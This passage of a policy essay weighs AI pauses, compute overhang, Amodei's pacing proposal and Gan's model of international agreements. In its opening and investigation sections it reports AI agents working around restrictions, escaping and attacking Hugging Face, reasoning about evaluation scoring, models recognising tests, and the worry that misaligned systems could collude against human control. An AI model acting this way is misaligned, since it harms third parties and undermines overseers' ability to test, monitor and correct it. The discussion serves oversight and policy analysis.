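On the day it made that connection, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports a success in a different case. A model that a limited group of staff used for long tasks sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

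This was iterative deployment without customers. Careful internal use can teach a developer a lot about safety, so a company whose progress no longer depends on sales could still learn this way. But it would lose outside scrutiny and the variety of outside users.

### Who investigates

OpenAI asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to Kahn, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and no access to the model most responsible. OpenAI limited them to the attack itself, excluding how its agents had first escaped and what happened after it discovered the attack. The company also hadn't kept about 10% of the agents' logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this.

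In an opinion article, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that the public knows about this failure and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly too strong in this case, because Hugging Face announced a break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed its role in it. Until then, outsiders could see the damage but not who was responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have seen nothing.

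Investigation matters because one bad action can have several explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. A developer that guesses the wrong cause may spend a whole cycle fixing the wrong thing.

According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR also thinks that outsiders should periodically assess risks across a whole company. In a progress report, METR (2026) called this much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. The Hugging Face incident supports that view, because an assessment tied to product releases could have missed the research model.

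### Failures that experience may not reveal

Some models can tell when they are being tested. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the evaluation would score them, and kept attacking partly because they had misunderstood the scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

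This makes real use more valuable as evidence, but it has a similar limitation. Suppose a model handles 400 million requests without a serious failure. We can then be 95% confident that it fails seriously less than once in about 130 million requests of the same kind. We would still know almost nothing about how it behaves in a situation that never came up, such as a chance to disable the monitoring system. A model that misbehaves only when it has such a chance could have a perfect record until then.

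Harms that take time to appear also leave less time for correction. If a harm takes nine months to become visible, as emotional dependence on a chatbot might, developers can't start correcting it until month ten. With three-month cycles, that leaves time for nine corrections in a 36-month takeoff, but only one in a 12-month takeoff.

The strongest objection to learning by trial and correction is that some failures are irreversible, and the first one may leave nobody able to try again. Defenders of iterative deployment reply that smaller versions of a failure usually come first. Narayanan thinks progress will be gradual enough to provide warnings, and that if no warning comes, it will most likely be because people weren't measuring the right things. Cotra doubts that defences would keep up, because if powerful AI systems are misaligned, they may work together against human control instead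 of keeping one another in check.

The Hugging Face incident gives each of them some support. It was a serious failure with recoverable losses, and it led OpenAI to suspend some training and delay a release, which is how a warning is supposed to work. But it followed weeks of smaller warnings that OpenAI didn't act on, and the model involved had never been on sale.

The reply also fails if the first serious case is already a catastrophe. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a controlled trial showing that AI could guide untrained students through making a deadly virus. Narayanan would rather secure the supply of materials than restrict AI, but accepted that some kind of pause might be justified if the evidence was strong and freely available models couldn't do the same. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that this last condition might not hold for long.

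## What a pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause would give people time to correct mistakes, but it could also make progress faster afterwards. Suppose a government bans all improvement in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. If chips keep getting better in the meantime, developers can immediately train much larger models, and capabilities jump back towards the level they would have reached without the ban. Safety researchers would have no new models to study during the ban and little time with each one after it. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 article by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes this worry. The overhang is the unused potential for progress that builds up during the ban.

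The argument assumes that chips and methods keep improving during the ban, either simply with time or because someone keeps funding the work. If customers' money and feedback drive the improvement, stopping deployment stops the improvement too, and little potential builds up.

### Sales during a ban on training

A ban on large training runs would leave existing models on sale. Guthmann (2026) writes in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* that companies could still fine-tune old models with a small fraction of the original compute, build better software around them, reorganise work to use them and serve them more cheaply. Guthmann asks how much a pause would reduce economic growth and capability each year, and had found no good analysis of the question.

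A developer might even make more money during such a ban. If Anthropic could no longer use most of its compute for training and research, it could use those chips to serve roughly three times as many requests. As long as there was enough demand, revenue would rise while research spending fell. Anthropic would also keep receiving chips under contracts it has already signed, so it could be much better equipped to train a large model when the ban ended.

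### A two-year pause under three models

Suppose capability is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the methods that use them. In a normal year, chips double and methods improve by half, so capability triples. The best model just before the pause has a capability of 1. Without the pause, the best model would reach 9 after two years and 81 after four. These growth rates are only illustrative.

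In the time-driven model, chips and methods improve over time regardless of sales. Only a halt to chip production changes this, because it keeps the number of chips constant.

In the deployment-driven model, all progress comes from customers' money and feedback. If customers can't get new models, or developers can't get the chips to serve more customers, progress runs at half its usual speed.

In the spending-driven model, half of the money comes from customers and slows in the same way. The other half comes from investors, who keep paying because they expect the pause to end on time. Progress therefore continues at three-quarters speed if training or releases stop. If chip production stops, developers spend the chip budget on research, and methods improve by 75% a year instead of 50%.

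Small experiments continue in every case, and normal growth resumes after two years:

| What drives progress | What stops | Last day of the pause | Just after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Large training runs | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Time | New releases | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Time | Chip production | 2.3 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Deployment | Large training runs | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| Deployment | New releases | 3 | 3 | 27 |
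| Deployment | Chip production | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Spending | Large training runs | 1 | 5.2 | 47 |
| Spending | New releases | 5.2 | 5.2 | 47 |
| Spending | Chip production | 3.1 | 3.1 | 28 |

When a halt to training ends, the best model suddenly improves, ninefold if time drives progress and threefold if deployment does. The table ignores the months that the first large run would take. If time drives progress, the pause doesn't affect where AI stands two years later. If deployment drives it, AI ends up a year behind, or two years behind if the government also takes existing models off the market, since progress would then stop completely.

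A halt to releases produces the same jump for the public, but not inside the companies, which keep training better models during the halt. It also leaves the research-automation loop running. If AI does much of the research, companies could move far beyond the levels in the table while selling only old models.

Halting chip production would leave AI furthest behind two years later under all three models, with no jump at the end. But developers could still train better models on the chips they already have. Halting both training and chip production would keep the best AI model at 1 and limit the later jump to 2.3 in the time-driven model.

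The spending figures depend heavily on investors. If investors stopped adding money during a halt to training, progress would run at a quarter of its usual speed. The jump would then be only 1.7-fold, and two years later AI would be at 16 instead of 47.

### Have other technologies had an overhang?

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear trend followed by a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. It counted only pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and only catch-up growth that came from better inputs.

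The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, after private buyers could get jet engines. The record then rose quickly for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people had spent much money on record-breaking cars. If the technology had been more important, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

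The graph for fibre-optic cables looked most like an overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. One generation of cable needed three design changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement.

AI Impacts concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. It gave several possible reasons:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines, some of which remain.
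- A ban drives away investors and talent, and the talent is slow to come back.
- The input may stop improving too, because a ban removes some of the demand for it. Fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs.

The last reason is another form of the deployment-driven model and is the most relevant to AI. The first is a reason to doubt that a pause will end cleanly, but it doesn't help predict what would follow if it did. The second has weakened since 2023. AI Impacts was describing new technologies that depend on promises, whereas the leading AI developers now have large revenues from products that would stay on sale during a training ban.

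The search covered several hundred graphs, but it is also weaker evidence than that number might suggest. We need to know how often rapid growth followed a pause that was imposed from outside while the inputs kept improving, and there have been very few such pauses. One possible example is the naval treaties that restricted battleship building from 1922 to 1936. Aircraft improved greatly during those years, and the United States then built aircraft carriers extraordinarily fast in the 1940s. But the country was at war and would have built many ships even without the treaties.

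### Do producers forget?

Cumulative production never goes down, so Wright's law implies that a factory could close for two years and reopen with all its experience intact. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found instead that knowledge gained through production fades quickly, and that cumulative output greatly overstates how long learning lasts. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found evidence of forgetting as well as learning in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner.

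Forgetting could matter a lot in a long pause. If an idle factory loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month, it has 38% left after two years. At a 20% learning rate (an exponent of 0.32), its first units after reopening would cost 37% more than its last ones before closing.

Later evidence suggests forgetting may be slower. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records of America's wartime shipyards and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had reported. The Minneapolis Fed describes research on strikes at Lockheed and another aircraft maker, which found that costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. But supervisors had kept production going, so the companies kept practising.

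AI developers would forget only some of what they know. Trained models and written code don't get worse in storage. But engineers who manage training runs on hundreds of thousands of chips learn things they may never write down, and a two-year ban would give many of them a reason to leave. Chipmakers also improve yields through practice. Forgetting would therefore reduce the overhang after a halt to training or chip production, but it would have little effect after a halt to releases, because the teams would keep working.

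### *Agreements Have a Clock*

A growing stock of chips also makes a pause harder to enforce. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop improving AI while continuing safety research. Capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

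dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^(1/2)

Here K is the country's compute, x is the share it uses for capability research, and φ is how much AI helps with that research. φ rises tenfold between the two milestones. Compute doubles every six months with or without a pause. The exponent of one half is the research elasticity, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and its second half takes about three months.

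This model has an overhang. During a two-year pause, compute grows 16-fold, so research starts four times as fast when the pause ends. Gan's equations imply that the takeoff then lasts 6.5 months instead of 18.

The same growth helps a country that cheats. The follower starts six months behind, but it gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source dries up as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level if it secretly resumes development at the start of the pause. If it waits until compute has grown, it needs less time, and the leader has less time to find out and respond:

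| Months into the pause | Months for a secret programme to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

A rate of 0.032 detections a month gives a 32% chance of catching a secret programme before it draws level. With the payoffs Gan assigns, that is just enough to deter cheating. A country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from the open race that follows if it is caught. The expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5.

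Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's example, this limits monitoring to 0.056 detections a month, which is too little to sustain cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries must also do the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

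Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the specific months mean little. The deterrence standard is also low, because it requires only that cheating not benefit a country on average. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats and overtakes the paused leader still doesn't finish first, because the leader moves much faster once it restarts, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

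The result that a growing chip stock leaves less time to respond is more robust, but it depends on the assumption that compute grows during the pause at the same rate as before. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment. To see how much this matters, we can use Gan's formula for two equally capable countries, in which cheating pays off once a secret programme has covered as much ground as the first 12 months of an ordinary takeoff. The time this takes, starting d months into the pause, is

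w(d) = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(12γ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

where γ is half the growth rate of compute. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total recently has, cooperation can last until about month 17. If it doesn't grow at all, w stays at 12 months and the agreement never expires for this reason. An agreement that also limited chip production could therefore last longer with the same inspectors. The deployment-driven model gives a similar reason for optimism, because a pause that reduced revenue would slow the purchase of chips without a separate rule.

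### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AI above a certain level of capability.

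Dario Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that this had changed. He gave two reasons, the speedup in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

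1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law limiting the speed of self-improvement. Under the law, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version of this restriction. It also delayed the start of training for its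 next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

These measures leave most of the revenue loop running. Anthropic can sell its new model during the waiting period, buy chips with the proceeds and keep using the previous model for research. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests investors didn't expect the limits to cost the company much, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

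Gan's model is a reason for caution about waiting periods when a rival country keeps racing. One rule in the model, similar to Amodei's proposal, makes researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. This lowers the chance that the leading country's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up and its AI is very capable but less safe. A rule that limits the leader's research to 5% of its compute throughout and devotes 25% to safety lowers the worldwide risk to 41%. The starting risks are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that the timing of a slowdown may matter as much as its size.

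Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but criticizes the proposal for letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But he thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is "woefully inadequate" and that its strategy of leading by example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

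### When only some take part

A company that stops alone loses customers, and their money goes to its rivals. If deployment drives progress, a lone pause is less useful than it looks, because those customers then pay for much of the same progress elsewhere. Anthropic has made the related argument that one laboratory pausing would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is needed (Quartz, 2026). Lawfare reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

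Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a trap in which everyone might prefer to slow down but nobody can risk going first. American competition law is another obstacle because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

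In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Four of the people supposedly trapped in the race, Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, say that AI poses a huge danger, and they could simply talk to one another. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Karpf reports that Musk and Altman both later responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Praising an essay is much easier than giving up sales, so this is only mild evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction.

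Countries may have more room to act alone than companies do. In Gan's example, a one-year pause by the leading country alone lowers the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a mutual one-year pause lowers it to 27%. But the rival has caught up by the end of the year, so the leader can't keep pausing alone. These figures also assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the lone pause leaves the risk at 94%.

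A pause by the leader would also slow any follower that depends on its ideas. *America First* makes this argument about open-weight models from other countries, which may owe much of their progress to American laboratories. But it adds that these laboratories could release models more slowly without slowing their internal progress by much, so followers could fall further behind.

### Short pauses and long ones

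People disagree about whether each month of a long pause is worth more or less than each month of a short one. Part of the reason is that a pause can delay powerful AI, make it safer or both. Gan's model gives different answers for the two. This table shows mutual pauses that begin at the start of takeoff, with the timings worked out from Gan's equations:

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay to the end of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
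|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 80% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.9 months | 31.9 months | 1.5% |

The first year of a pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because faster progress after the restart makes up for the rest. The fourth year delays it by ten months, so longer pauses produce more delay per month of pausing. But the risk falls by more than four percentage points a month in the first year and by less than a tenth of a point a month in the fourth.

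The low risks in the bottom rows are hard to believe. After a four-year pause, AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing every human scientist in under two months, yet the chance of catastrophe is only 1.5%. The risk is this low because Gan assumes that safety lessons from a paused model protect people equally well from much stronger ones. If researchers need to study each new level of capability, a long pause followed by a very fast takeoff would be far more dangerous than the table suggests, and several shorter pauses at different levels might be better. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 is another reason to doubt Gan's assumption.

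A pause can also be too short for anyone to learn from it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if superintelligence is six model generations away, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days. By the same calculation, the proposed legal waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. But six separate 14-day waits aren't equivalent to one 84-day pause if finding and fixing a serious failure takes three months. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

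Investors' expectations are another reason long pauses cause more delay per month. Suppose investors keep buying chips and funding research as usual for the first year of a training ban, then lose confidence and stop. A one-year ban would cause no lasting delay, because a full year's progress would accumulate for use after the ban. A two-year ban would cause one year of delay, all from the second year. A government that announced a fixed end date would reassure investors and so make the overhang larger.
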